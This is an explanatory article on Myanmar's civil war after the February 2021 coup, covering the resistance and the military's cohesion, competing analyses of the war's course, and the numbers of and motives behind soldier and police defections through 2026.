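# Myanmar after the 2021 coup: civil war against an army that did not split

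## From the February 2021 coup to civil war

The Myanmar civil war is an armed conflict between the country's military and its opponents, who include both groups formed in response to the coup of 1 February 2021 and ethnic minority armies, most of them decades older. It grew out of mass protests and strikes that the security forces put down by shooting people, and it was still going on in December 2026. The military, or Tatmadaw (many opponents say Sit-Tat, which drops the honorific), has lost towns and bases, and thousands of its soldiers have surrendered. But no large body of troops has changed sides. Many people in Myanmar had hoped that a large defection would bring down their rulers, as one did the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos in 1986.

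### Soldiers in politics since 1962

Myanmar, then called Burma, became independent from Britain in 1948 and has had ethnic insurgencies ever since. The army took power under General Ne Win in 1962. From then on, soldiers either ran the country or kept a veto over civilian governments.

Civilians came closest to removing Myanmar's military rulers in 1988. Riot police killed a student in Rangoon (now Yangon), student protests spread, and on 8 August hundreds of thousands of people joined a general strike. Troops opened fire with automatic weapons. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) puts the dead at more than 1,000 in three days. Committees of students, monks and workers took over the running of dozens of towns. Several hundred men of the air force briefly joined the protests, but hardly anyone else in uniform did. On 18 September the military set up a new junta, which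 cleared the streets with gunfire.

The generals allowed an election in 1990, lost heavily to Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD), and refused to honour the result. They then spent most of the next two decades writing their power into law, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Myanmar* (2026) recounts. The 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military, enough to block any amendment, and left it in control of important ministries. The NLD boycotted the first election under these rules, in 2010, and the military's party, the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), won. In 2015 the NLD took part and won. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency, so she governed as State Counsellor.

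Aung San Suu Kyi had no authority over the army, but her government defended its campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in the western state of Rakhine. The campaign killed at least 6,700 people in August and September 2017, and the violence of 2016 and 2017 drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

In November 2020 the NLD won again by a large margin. The military alleged 8.6 million irregularities in the vote but presented no evidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the generals saw the NLD's repeated victories as a long-term threat to their rule.

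### The coup, the strikes and the first armed groups

On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to sit, soldiers detained Suu Kyi and other senior members of her government. Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, declared a one-year state of emergency and renewed it repeatedly until 2025.

Doctors and nurses in state hospitals stopped work within days of the coup. Teachers, railway workers, bank staff and civil servants followed, and the strikes became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM). The strikers hoped to keep the new rulers from consolidating power by leaving them unable to run trains, hospitals or tax offices. It was a civilian movement, though some soldiers and police officers later joined. Large street protests accompanied the strikes. At first, many protesters treated the security forces as people they might win over. A photograph from Yangon on 6 February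 shows a row of riot police holding roses that protesters had given them.

The security forces killed more than 600 people while putting down the protests. One of the worst days was 27 March, Armed Forces Day, when troops killed more than 100 people in towns around the country while Min Aung Hlaing presided over a parade in the capital, Naypyidaw. By then the strikers had lost their pay, and many faced arrest. Peaceful protest continued in places, but fewer and fewer people expected it to dislodge the generals.

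Armed resistance started locally, before any national leadership had called for it. By late March dozens of protesters a day were travelling to the borderlands to train with the ethnic armies there. Others made weapons at home, and protesters in the north-western town of Kalay used such weapons against troops attacking their camp. In late April people in Mindat, a hill town in Chin State, fought the army for four days, some with traditional hunting guns.

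Elected members of parliament who had escaped arrest set up a committee to act in parliament's name. The committee consulted ethnic organizations, parties, trade unions and student leaders, and together they adopted a Federal Democracy Charter in place of the 2008 constitution. On 16 April 2021 they announced a parallel government, the National Unity Government (NUG). It had members of ethnic minorities in senior posts, and its declared aim was a federal democratic union. This was partly an offer to the minority armies, which had fought for autonomy under every previous government, including the NLD's.

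On 5 May the NUG announced a People's Defence Force as the forerunner of a federal army. The regime designated it a terrorist organization three days later. On 7 September, seven months after the coup, NUG acting president Duwa Lashi La declared a "people's defensive war" and urged citizens everywhere to revolt. The NUG was trying to lead a war that others had begun, and many of the local groups never came under its command.

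The People's Defence Forces (PDFs) are armed groups that formed after the coup, some under NUG command and many with only loose ties to it. Most PDF fighters, like most of the military's soldiers, are Bamar, the country's majority ethnic group. There are also more than 20 ethnic armed organizations (EAOs), most with their own territory and aims. The Kachin Independence Army in the north and the Karen National Union in the south-east are two of the larger ones that have fought alongside PDFs. Three others form the Brotherhood Alliance: the Arakan Army (AA) in Rakhine State, and the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) and Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA) in northern Shan State. Village militias known as Pyu Saw Htee fight on the military's side. China supports the military and has brokered ceasefires between it and some of the EAOs.

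### Why so much hung on the soldiers

An unarmed movement cannot defeat troops who keep firing, so much of the research on such movements is about when troops stop. In "Why Civil Resistance Works", Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Part of their explanation is that soldiers find it harder to justify shooting people who do not threaten them, and safer to defect to their side. Their later book of the same name adds that nonviolent movements draw in more people, and that wide participation helps to shift loyalties, including those of soldiers.

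The 2008 study recorded whether the security forces defected during each campaign, defining defection as a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out orders. Individual desertions did not count, but a garrison's refusal to leave its barracks could. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when the security forces defected than when they did not.

That is a ratio of odds, full success against failure, and cannot be a ratio of probabilities when over half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded anyway. If the odds without defection were one to ten, defection would lift them to more than four to one. This is still a very large effect, and there are reasons to hold it loosely:

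- It rests on 94 nonviolent campaigns, and movements that a government crushed in their infancy are missing from the data.
- The study counted any defection up to the end of a campaign. Soldiers who abandon a ruler because he is already falling look the same in the data as soldiers who bring him down, and Stephan and Chenoweth say plainly that their design cannot establish cause.
- Defections occurred in only about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half won without them.
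- Nonviolent methods did not make defection significantly more likely.

For violent campaigns, the effect of defection was not statistically significant, though the estimate was that it roughly doubled the odds of success. The famous figure applies only to unarmed movements, and Myanmar's resistance was largely armed by the second half of 2021. Chenoweth has also cautioned, using Egypt as the example, that a change of sides may leave the system much as it was, in an essay listed as Dawson College's *changing sides doesnt always make for transformation* (2017).

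In *Defect or Defend* (2015), Terence Lee examines why some armies turn against a regime during mass protests while others defend it. He compares two Asian uprisings that won military support, in the Philippines and Indonesia, with two that soldiers crushed, in China and Burma. He argues that the outcome depends on how the regime shares power. A ruler who governs through personal favour promotes his friends and leaves other officers with grievances, and mass protest gives those officers an opportunity to act. In Manila in 1986, officers whose plot against Marcos had been discovered barricaded themselves in two camps. Hundreds of thousands of civilians stood between them and his tanks, the tanks withdrew, and the mutiny spread through the forces. Where the leadership shares power through institutions, as Lee argues it did in Burma, officers have a stake in the regime and ways to settle their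 disputes within it.

Personal rule may also have the opposite effect. If a leader fills the security forces with loyalists who will lose everything if he goes, they may be more willing to shoot for him. Four cases are too few to settle the question. *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018) drew on a survey of forty confrontations between dictators and mass protest from 1946 to 2014, and found that the type of regime and the army's own record of human rights violations explain much of what an army does.

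The protesters handing out roses in 2021 were unlikely to win over Myanmar's army. The officers had no separate ruler to abandon, since the commander-in-chief had seized power himself, and after 2017 they had good reason to fear a government that might put them on trial. Stephan and Chenoweth had already identified Burma in 1988–90 as an exception to their general finding that nonviolent campaigns tend to succeed more often than violent ones. The movement of those years was huge and nonviolent, but it never gave soldiers an incentive to disobey.

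### The war to December 2026

For two years the military held the cities and lost ground in the countryside, while the PDFs grew to a claimed 65,000 fighters in 2022. In October 2023 the Brotherhood Alliance launched Operation 1027, an offensive in northern Shan State, and by the end of 2024 its members had taken two of the military's regional headquarters. The regime introduced conscription in February 2024, and by 2025 it had regained many of the areas it had lost. *Myanmar's Fragmented Future* (Sumlut and Zulueta-Fülscher) attributes this recovery mainly to conscripts and to help from China and Russia.

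The regime then held elections in three rounds from 28 December 2025 to late January 2026. Voting took place only in areas under military control, 236 of 330 townships. The rules kept out the major opposition parties, and before the first round the authorities had charged more than 200 people under a law against opposing or disrupting the vote. The USDP won 232 of the 263 contested seats in the lower house and 109 of 157 in the upper. Min Aung Hlaing became president on 3 April 2026. He had to give up his post as commander-in-chief, but he placed loyal officers in the key commands. Retired generals make up the new, nominally civilian government. China was the first to congratulate the new government, and few other governments have recognized the election result.

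Civilians fared worse under the new administration. In July the conflict monitor ACLED reported a sharp rise in military attacks on civilians and attributed it to the new commander-in-chief's tactics, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar military escalates civilian killings, monitor warns, amid diplomatic push* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *Myanmar military escalates civilian killings under new command, monitor reports* (2026) adds that ACLED had recorded more than a dozen mass killings that year, with over 450 civilians dead. On 28 September an air strike on a riverside market in Kyauktaw, in Rakhine State, killed 50 people, according to AFP's *Myanmar airstrike death toll hits 50 as families gather bodies* (2026). At the start of December, the Burmese news outlet DVB reported in *At least 100 killed and 190 injured in 63 Myanmar military airstrikes* (2026) that the strikes had caused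 these casualties since the International Court of Justice gave its genocide ruling.

ACLED had counted 100,114 deaths since the coup by 1 July 2026, including fighters and civilians on all sides, according to The Straits Times' *'Nothing left except death'* (2026). ACLED relies on media reports, so its count probably misses deaths in places that reporters don't reach. No official verified figure exists, and estimates vary widely. Counts of civilians alone are far lower. The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Burmese group that documents individual victims, had recorded 6,087 civilians killed by the end of 2024.

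The United Nations estimates that 3.7 million people are displaced inside Myanmar. According to the UN refugee agency, about 299,000 more had fled to neighbouring countries by May 2026. CNA's *Local aid groups in Myanmar step up to help vulnerable communities* (2026) reported that about 16.2 million people needed humanitarian aid that year. Foreign donors were cutting their funding, and the UN human rights office warned in June that the cuts threatened local efforts to protect civilians, while foreign suppliers kept sending the military arms and jet fuel, according to Global Issues' *Myanmar* (2026).

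## Three readings of what decides the war

Analysts agree that the war went against the military until 2024 and turned partly in its favour in 2025. They disagree about why, and so about what would end the war.

Some analysts think cohesion decides the war, because an army that does not split will outlast an uprising however much territory it loses. Others put more weight on attrition, because an army can keep its generals' loyalty and still run out of soldiers able to fight. A third group focuses on whether the army's opponents can act together and on what China and the other neighbours allow. Few analysts hold only one of these views, and some of the best arguments for one come from people better known for another.

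### Cohesion: the army has only to avoid losing

Andrew Selth, of Griffith University in Australia, put the case for cohesion most plainly in June 2022, when the resistance was growing fast and experienced observers had started to ask whether it could win. In *Myanmar's civil war and the myth of military victory*, Selth (2022) answered that it was hard to see the generals beaten by force of arms as long as their troops stayed largely loyal and cohesive and Russia and China kept backing them. The generals might lose the country's edges, as earlier governments had, but they should survive in the Bamar heartland. A regime in that position can stay in power without winning the war. Selth expected a stalemate that could last for years.

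He also wrote that the picture would change if a major combat unit mutinied or a foreign government supplied the PDFs with modern weapons such as shoulder-fired missiles. No large unit has changed sides since. According to Selth's *Another sad anniversary in Myanmar* (2025), no foreign government had given the NUG lethal aid as of January 2025.

His emphasis on whole units dates from a dispute in the first year of the war over how many defections would matter. A senior NUG figure had claimed that up to 3 percent of the military had already left, and that losing another 0.4 percent would bring the institution down like a row of dominoes. Selth (2021), in *Could defections threaten the survival of Myanmar's military regime?*, saw no grounds for such a threshold. A few thousand leavers, most of them young soldiers from the ranks, would not seriously weaken security forces he put at about 400,000.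 For that to happen, high-ranking officers would have to leave and take major combat units with them. But the army chooses its regional commanders for their loyalty and its intelligence services watch them closely, so a plot big enough to matter would probably leak.

Morgan Michaels, who runs the Myanmar Conflict Map at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, extends this argument to the period after the army's major defeats. In *Myanmar's war to nowhere*, Michaels (2025) argues that the usual kinds of pressure do not work on this army because constant fighting is normal for it and justifies its rule, and heavy losses have only made it more determined. He thinks its opponents would most likely have to defeat it across the whole country at once, so badly that it could not recover, which no alliance has come close to doing in eight decades.

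Min Aung Hlaing had presided over some of the worst defeats in the army's history, and many officers were unhappy with him, but nobody removed him. *War by other means* (Michaels, April 2026) explains that senior commanders feared a forcible removal would damage the army's cohesion and the standing of the commander-in-chief's office. Some hoped instead that the elections would loosen his grip in an orderly way. If that is right, the army can hold together without much confidence in its leader. Michaels judged that the threat of collapse had "seemingly subsided" and that the military's position on the battlefield was steadily improving. He was blunter with the Associated Press that month, predicting that the military would reassert itself and the resistance movement would "peter out" (Arab News, *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war*, 2026). He still expected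 some armed resistance to continue until there was a negotiated political settlement.

Most of *War by other means* is about what could go wrong for the generals. The military's party, the USDP, won more seats than Min Aung Hlaing wanted, and before the vote its leaders were telling intermediaries that they would keep him from the presidency. The new commander-in-chief, Ye Win Oo, is a loyalist with a weak position among his fellow officers. That ought to make him pliable, but Min Aung Hlaing got the same job in 2011 because he seemed weak and pliable. Michaels argues that the regime's opponents are unlikely to bring it down by fighting as they do now, but his paper gives little support to the claim that the regime is safe.

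Explaining the army's survival by its cohesion is circular if the only evidence of cohesion is that the army has survived. Selth avoids this by saying in advance what a split would look like. But his second condition is Russian and Chinese backing, so even he does not attribute the regime's survival to the soldiers alone.

### Attrition: loyal at the top and hollow underneath

In a 2023 analysis for the United States Institute of Peace, visiting scholar Ye Myo Hein challenged the assumption that the military was too big to fail. He used interviews with deserters and defectors, internal military documents and casualty records. He concluded that the armed forces had about 150,000 people, no more than half the usual estimate, and were shrinking.

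According to Ye Myo Hein, commanders with too few infantry send support staff to the front and train soldiers' wives to defend the bases. They ask for ceasefires in one region so that they can move troops to another. They also rely more on aircraft, which cannot hold territory. He wrote that an army in that state could barely sustain itself as a fighting force, much less as a government, and that it was no longer reasonable to assume it would win. He wanted foreign governments to stop treating its victory as certain. His argument does not depend on a mutiny, because the army would be too small for the war it was fighting even if every general stayed loyal.

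By October 2024 the army had suffered a year of defeats, including the loss of its north-eastern command at Lashio, yet few officers had openly turned on the leadership. USIP's *The Myanmar Military's Institutional Resilience* attributes this to the generals' growing use of coercion as belief in the army's mission faded and the rewards of service shrank. Coercion kept officers in line but weakened the army in battle. For example, Min Aung Hlaing rotated, removed or arrested dozens of experienced commanders and replaced them with people who had no combat experience. The paper judged collapse unlikely in the near term, but forecast that the regime would keep losing ground and that the losses would eventually change key commanders' calculations and bring about a collapse or a major transformation.

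Selth argues that the army can't lose until it splits or its enemies get much better weapons, whereas the USIP analysis expects it to lose first and split as a result. Two people could therefore agree on everything known about officers' loyalty in 2024 and still expect opposite outcomes. The two views partly overlap, though, because the USIP analysis also treats disloyalty among mid-level officers as necessary for a wider collapse.

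*Myanmar Is Not 'in Transition'*, published in The Diplomat and reposted by the Lemkin Institute, replies directly to Michaels's April 2026 article. It mainly objects that he writes about rivalries among generals and leaves out the people fighting them. It argues that the war changed decisively in Sagaing and Magway, the central regions where the army used to be safe. Hundreds of small PDF groups there, many trained by ethnic armies, are said to have worn down the army's manpower and supplies and made it hard for troops to move. The reply considers Operation 1027 unthinkable without them. It argues for continued Western support of the resistance but does not estimate when the army might fall. It concedes that momentum had swung back to the regime, "momentarily at least", and blames Chinese help for that.

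Damien Kingsbury of Deakin University was more optimistic about the resistance. In an April 2026 article for The Conversation, republished by Scroll.in, he called the war a stalemate in which the anti-junta forces had the upper hand on balance, and said their victory might be only a matter of time. He expected the army to fall back on the central valley between Mandalay and Yangon, and thought the question was whether it could rebuild from there. Kingsbury was not responding to Michaels, but he read the same month very differently.

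Kingsbury's evidence is thinner than Ye Myo Hein's. He relies partly on the claim that the army controls only a little over a fifth of the country, which is close to the 21 percent in a BBC study. New Mandala's *Myanmar and the perils of prediction* had already criticised that study in 2025 because much of the "lost" land was remote mountain and jungle where few people live. Kingsbury also says little about the towns the army had retaken by the time he wrote.

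### The resistance's divisions and the neighbours' choices

Michaels is a leading source for this view too. Much of *Myanmar's war to nowhere* is a bleak account of the army's opponents. Ethnic armies hold most of the captured territory, and some of the strongest want neither democracy nor federalism. The NUG cannot command its own fighters because it cannot supply them with enough money or weapons. Selth (2025), in *The harsh realities of Myanmar's current situation*, cites the researcher David Scott Mathieson as saying that ethnic armies outside the NUG's command won most of the resistance's victories in 2024.

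A coalition like this can do great damage when its members happen to attack together. But each member can make its own peace, and every separate ceasefire frees the army's soldiers to fight the others. An army that can fight its enemies one at a time needs fewer troops, and perhaps less willing ones, than one that has to fight them all at once.

Michaels thinks China wants neither side to win. Parts of its security establishment backed Operation 1027 as a blow against the scam centres on its border. When the offensive went much further and the regime looked as if it might fall, Beijing restrained the Brotherhood Alliance and supported the generals with weapons and finance. Michaels set out three possible courses for the war, none of them a resistance victory: more fighting at the same level, ceasefires with some groups, or ceasefires with many. He also expected violence to continue even if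 the army fell, since many of the armed groups were already fighting one another.

In *Misreading Myanmar's War*, Lucas Myers (2026) of the University of Maryland attributes the reversal of 2025 mainly to the resistance's disunity, its shortage of arms, and Chinese intervention. He thinks Chinese intervention matters most because it made the other two worse. His example is Falam, a town in Chin State that resistance forces captured in April 2025. They held it for about a year, then withdrew after six months of shelling, air strikes and infantry assaults, and the retreating fighters cited a lack of ammunition. Local units like theirs had depended on a supply line that began with the United Wa State Army, a neutral force on the Chinese border. The Wa had stopped passing weapons on under pressure from Beijing.

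The loyalty of the regime's soldiers plays almost no part in this account. Myers treats conscription and better drones as secondary factors. He forecast a prolonged stalemate and argued that the United States should not recognize the regime on the assumption that it was about to win.

ACLED reaches a similar position from its event data. Its *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support*, with data to November 2025, credits Chinese backing with saving the regime from the threat posed by Operation 1027. It attributes the resistance's setbacks partly to poor coordination and the lack of a shared political aim beyond ending military rule. ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (August 2026) forecast that over the next six months the military would keep its overall advantage, shift its effort towards Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, and fail to win decisively. One reason it gives is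 also part of the attrition argument. Young people are leaving the country to avoid conscription and find work, and the army is running short of potential recruits.

China has strong influence over only some of the armed groups, which weakens the case that it is the main cause of the war's course. Selth noted in January 2025 that Beijing could close border crossings to the MNDAA and deny it electricity, fuel and food, but had no such leverage over most other groups. Myers agrees that China pushed two members of the Brotherhood Alliance out of the war but failed to do the same with the Arakan Army or the Kachin Independence Army.

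The disunity reading is also disputed. The reply in The Diplomat argues that outsiders mistake diversity for weakness because they expect a single chain of command, which a federal movement was never going to have. It cites the council that the NUG and four ethnic organizations formed in March 2026. Myers also counts the council as progress but notes that an earlier attempt at unity did not resolve the coalition's divisions.

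### How the forecasts fared

Early on, many experts wrongly expected the generals to crush the uprising, as they had crushed earlier ones. After Operation 1027, commentators instead underestimated the junta. Selth collected some of the phrases they used to describe it in late 2023 and early 2024, including "mortally wounded" and "on the brink of collapse". New Mandala attributes the optimism of activists and other supporters to bad data, disinformation and wishful thinking.

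In early 2024 Rahman Yaacob predicted in the Lowy Institute's *The Myanmar Junta* that the junta would probably collapse, barring diplomatic or military intervention from outside. He based this forecast, which failed, on troop numbers. By a traditional rule, a government needs 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants to defeat an insurgency, or more than a million for Myanmar's 53 million people. Even a much lower estimate, 2.8 per 1,000, gives nearly 150,000, about twice the 70,000 combat soldiers the regime was thought to have.

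The intervention he had allowed for as an exception came, and the regime also conscripted tens of thousands of men, so the troop numbers moved against him too. These events fit both the attrition and the cohesion readings. Someone who believes in attrition can say that the army was losing until China stepped in, while someone who believes in cohesion can answer that a less disciplined army would have broken in 2024, before help could do it any good.

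Confidence in the regime's decline lasted through most of 2024. According to another Lowy Institute article, regaining the initiative seemed, for now, "an impossible task" for the army. In November, Koh's *How Myanmar's Civil War Could Actually End*, published in Time, reported that close observers thought the end was clear, if not near. The more careful USIP forecast was right that the army would not collapse soon, but wrong that it would keep losing ground.

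The sceptics did better. In 2024, World Politics Review published *Myanmar's Civil War Is Heading Toward Stalemate, Not Regime Change*. A November 2023 summary in IISS's *Analysis*, from the height of the excitement, held that the regime would probably fight on unless its cohesion and morale collapsed completely. Selth's 2022 prediction has held up best, although forecasts of stalemate are the hardest to refute.

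By late 2025 the usual forecast was a partial recovery for the army, as in CFR's *Myanmar's Junta Forces Are Gaining Back Ground, Presaging a Long-Term Quagmire*. In January 2026 ISP-Myanmar's *State of Myanmar* compared what was coming to the decade after independence, when the army fought many insurgencies at once. The first half of 2026 favored the regime, which had retaken about 27 towns by July, according to ACLED.

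The military then attacked the Arakan Army in Rakhine by land, sea and air on 4 September. Burma News International's *Junta's 'Operation 4926' Offensive Stalls in Myanmar's Rakhine State* described heavy casualties and retreats after one week. By mid-November, Frontier Myanmar's *A failed counter-offensive?* (2026) called the result a standoff, and Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported the same in December. Results elsewhere were mixed. The military retook a village on the road between Magway and Chin State, according to DVB's *Myanmar military recaptures strategic village along Magway-Chin corridor* (2026). Two weeks later, the Kachin Independence Army captured an outpost in northern Shan State and cut a supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

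The stalled offensive is consistent with Michaels's prediction that the movement born of the coup would fade, because the Arakan Army is older than the coup and much stronger than most PDFs. But he also told the Associated Press that everything was in the military's favour, which now looks overstated. In early December, ACLED's forecast of an advantage without a decisive victory was holding, with two months left in the forecast period.

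### The points in dispute

Forecasts alone will not settle the argument, since a long stalemate is compatible with all three views. They differ more sharply on four narrower questions:

- What holds soldiers in place? If they stay out of conviction or because they have a stake in the regime, the army may survive further defeats intact. If they stay mainly out of fear, it could come apart quickly once officers doubt that the leadership can still punish them.
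- Can the regime replace willing troops? Michaels found in August 2025 that conscripts appeared to be fighting effectively and had not deserted en masse. The attrition argument needs that to be temporary, or needs the supply of recruits to run out.
- Can anyone defeat an army that has not split? The losses of 2023 and 2024 showed that it can be driven out of whole regions. Nobody has yet shown that it can be driven out of the centre.
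- How much do division and China matter? If they matter most, the groups beyond Beijing's reach should hold their ground while their supplies last, and a better-coordinated resistance should regain the initiative even against an army whose officers remain loyal.

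## How many soldiers and police left

By late 2024, between 4,000 and 6,000 soldiers and about 10,000 police officers had defected to the resistance, more than in any earlier uprising in Myanmar. These soldiers were still a small share of a military that had perhaps 200,000 to 350,000 members before the coup, and more soldiers deserted than defected.

These numbers are confusing partly because of the terms used. Defectors leave to side with the resistance, while deserters go home, into hiding or abroad. Soldiers who surrender give up their weapons to an enemy in front of them. Some tallies also include prisoners of war, who may not have chosen to leave. Helene Maria Kyed, who studies defection at the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), said in an interview carried by Mizzima that Burmese has no word for defection. Burmese news reports often use a phrase meaning "to come into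 the light", which covers both people who change sides and people who lay down their arms.

One person can also fit more than one category. *Defecting to Myanmar's Spring Revolution* (2024), a report by People's Goal, an organization that former officers founded, includes a former private's account among those of defectors. He said that after police arrested him for hanging around with friends at night, he had to choose between jail and the army. He once tried to run away from the front line, but the army caught him. He did not know about the CDM, so if he had escaped he would have been a deserter.

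### The counts up to 2024

The earliest counts covered only soldiers. Ah Lynn and Kyed estimated in *Defecting soldiers are a significant symbolic blow to Myanmar's military rule* that about 2,000 had defected by late 2021, and saw no sign of a major split. The number passed 3,000 in 2022, according to DIIS's *Soldiers in Myanmar defect after the coup*. Frontier Myanmar reported that People's Embrace, a group that helps people leave, had counted roughly 10,000 defections from the security forces by October 2022, about 8,000 of them in 2021.

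The NUG claimed that 3,236 soldiers and 9,091 police, 12,327 people in total, had left by the end of February 2023. Radio Free Asia's *Dwindling junta defections pose challenge for Myanmar opposition* notes that the NUG gave no evidence for these numbers, which were higher than those People's Embrace had recorded earlier. In May 2024, Kyed's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar*, published in New Mandala, reported that about 4,000 soldiers and 10,000 police had registered with the NUG, and that a larger but unverified number of soldiers had deserted.

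USIP's October 2024 paper on the military's resilience put the losses at no fewer than 5,800 defections and 15,000 desertions. It may have included defectors who never registered, since the NUG's count of soldiers had been growing by only about 50 a month. The USIP figures give these shares of the military's strength before the coup:

| Losses by October 2024 | Number | If strength was 200,000 | If strength was 350,000 |
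|---|---|---|---|
| Defections | 5,800 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Desertions | 15,000 | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Both | 20,800 | 10.4% | 5.9% |

An earlier USIP analysis judged that the usual pre-coup headcounts of 300,000 or more were inflated, so the higher percentages are probably closer to the truth. Even at those percentages, about 97 percent of soldiers had not changed sides. The senior NUG figure whom Selth disputed in 2021 had expected the army to fall once about 3.4 percent had left. By 2024, defections and desertions together had passed that level on either estimate, but the army was still fighting.

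The police left at a much higher rate than soldiers. If there were about 80,000 police before the coup, a commonly quoted figure, then the 10,000 who defected were one in eight. They were also invited to defect earlier, when protesters called on the officers at the barricades to join them, and the first crossed over on 9 February 2021. But the army does most of the fighting, so a combined total of 14,000 defectors makes the loss to the war effort look larger than it was.

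### How the resistance invited soldiers in

Soldiers had more reason to doubt they would be welcome, because the public saw them as the people doing the killing. According to Kyed, no earlier resistance movement in Myanmar had deliberately asked soldiers to join. In March 2021 Brigade 5 of the Karen National Union (KNU) posted a widely shared video in which six captured soldiers called for the fall of military dictatorship. The prisoners may have been saying what their captors wanted to hear, but the KNU spokesman made a new offer to treat them as CDM soldiers, let them live in KNU territory and welcome others.

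Soon afterwards two army captains, Nyi Thuta and Lin Htet Aung, announced from hiding that they had joined the CDM. They used Facebook, Telegram and media interviews to appeal to soldiers' disgust at violence against civilians and their resentment of conditions in the ranks. They also urged the public to accept soldiers who left. Kyed writes that in May 2021 Lin Htet Aung formed People's Embrace and Nyi Thuta formed People's Soldiers. People's Soldiers, which renamed itself People's Goal in 2022, dates its founding to March 2021.

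A soldier who wanted to leave could contact these groups online and get help escaping. Ko Thet, whose story Frontier Myanmar told, did so on his mother's advice. He slipped away from his base in Bago Region and eventually reached Kayin State, on the Thai border.

The two groups also lobbied the NUG, which on 23 August 2021 made defection one of its official strategies, alongside armed defence and protest. It promised defectors and their families security, material support and positions in a future federal army. People's Embrace ran the scheme for the NUG. After vetting, applicants received a registration code and could draw a monthly allowance. They had to denounce military dictatorship but did not have to support a party or fight. Only a few joined the armed resistance, so most defections shrank the army without adding fighters to the other side. Many defectors instead tried to persuade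 others, including former colleagues, to leave.

Defectors still faced suspicion after vetting. One captain told a People's Goal panel that the military had sent spies, though not many, and that his hosts shared nothing important with him for quite some time.

From April 2022 the NUG also paid cash to people who brought military equipment with them. The Chinland Defence Force, a resistance army in Chin State, had already done so. In April 2023 three soldiers and four police officers who brought weapons received $3,500 each, according to Radio Free Asia. The resistance badly needed the guns, since demand had tripled or quadrupled black-market prices for automatic weapons.

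There was never enough money to support defectors. Several ethnic armies gave them food, health care and temporary housing but could not keep up with demand, and many defectors eventually went to India or Thailand. Most foreign donors regarded support for defectors as lethal aid and would not fund it. The NUG also found it hard to justify spending on former soldiers while its own supporters were living in squalor.

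The NUG could not offer a general pardon either, because it maintains that anyone who committed serious crimes in uniform must face punishment. An official working on the question told a People's Goal panel that victims had a right to the truth, but asked what incentive anyone would have to defect if the resistance only punished defectors.

### Why defections surged, stalled and revived

According to New Mandala, departures of soldiers peaked between August 2021 and the middle of 2022, when the support groups and the NUG's new policy were having an effect. If People's Embrace's count is right, departures of soldiers and police combined fell earlier, from about 8,000 in 2021 to about 2,000 in the first ten months of 2022.

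The military had responded by sentencing defectors in hiding to death and spreading word that the resistance was killing defectors. It monitored soldiers' social media, and by early 2024 commanders were cutting troops off from outside news, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). That made an online campaign much harder to run. Defectors' hopes of asylum in a third country had also come to nothing, and some were struggling to live on what they received. The people most willing to leave had probably already left.

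Defections picked up again in 2023, this time among soldiers at the front. The NUG's prime minister said that about 500 people had defected from April to July, including battalion commanders with the rank of major, according to Asia Business Daily's *Myanma Military*. Burma News International's *Number of Military defectors on the rise in September* reported that four more defectors reached one KNU brigade in one week that September.

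Defectors' reasons seem to have changed over time. In memoirs that DIIS researchers helped publish in 2022, defectors wrote of shame and disgust at an army that was killing its own people, and of anger at corrupt superiors. Kyed reports that the resistance saw later defectors as more tired of combat and afraid of dying. Stated motives are weak evidence, however, because even defectors who only want to survive must denounce military dictatorship before they can register. The change also caused an argument within the resistance about how far to trust soldiers who had served through two or more years of atrocities.

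People's Goal bases its work on Stephan and Chenoweth's finding that campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defect, but that figure applies only to unarmed movements. In Myanmar from 2023, soldiers often left because the resistance had already taken bases. Such defections can speed up an army's defeat but are unlikely to start it.

The regime still makes examples of people who leave its forces. In September 2026 its information ministry announced that air strikes on an NUG headquarters had killed an air force defector, whom it named, according to DVB's *Myanmar Air Force defector among 6 killed in targeted airstrike* (2026).

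### A militia that changed sides and informants who stayed

The largest collective defection of 2023 was by the Karenni National People's Liberation Front (KNPLF), a militia in Kayah State that had been allied with the military but was not part of the regular army. It joined the resistance as a body, in what New Mandala calls the first large-scale collective defection by a militia of this kind.

The fact that the KNPLF changed sides is poor evidence that an army unit would do the same. The KNPLF was a Karenni organization with its own leaders, so when they changed sides, their men could follow the usual chain of command. An army battalion's officers answer to the generals, and soldiers have nearly always left as individuals. The case therefore does not meet Selth's test of the loss of major combat units.

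Other opponents of the regime stayed in their posts. The resistance calls them "watermelons" because they are green on the outside and red, the resistance's colour, on the inside. Reuters' *Myanmar's 'watermelons'* (2024) describes a police officer who spied for the resistance for about two years before fleeing. By late 2024 a specialised resistance unit was running a network of such informants, and one of its agents said new ones joined every week. BBC's *Soldier-spies in Myanmar help pro-democracy rebels make crucial gains* reports that the unit checks that recruits are not double agents, verifies their information where it can and passes it to local commanders, who use it to set ambushes or avoid attacks.

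A major whom the BBC calls Kyaw thought of defecting after seeing the bodies of tortured civilians. He and his wife decided he would be more useful as a spy, and he sends part of his pay to the People's Defence Forces to buy weapons. He worries about abandoning his ageing parents if he leaves. A navy corporal called Moe began spying because his pregnant wife was convinced that the military was losing and that he would die. In March 2024 the resistance attacked his ship and killed seven of the men with him. The resistance unit that handles the spies cannot tell its own side whom to spare. When Moe's superiors were about to send him to another dangerous front, the unit smuggled him out through a network of monasteries and safe houses.

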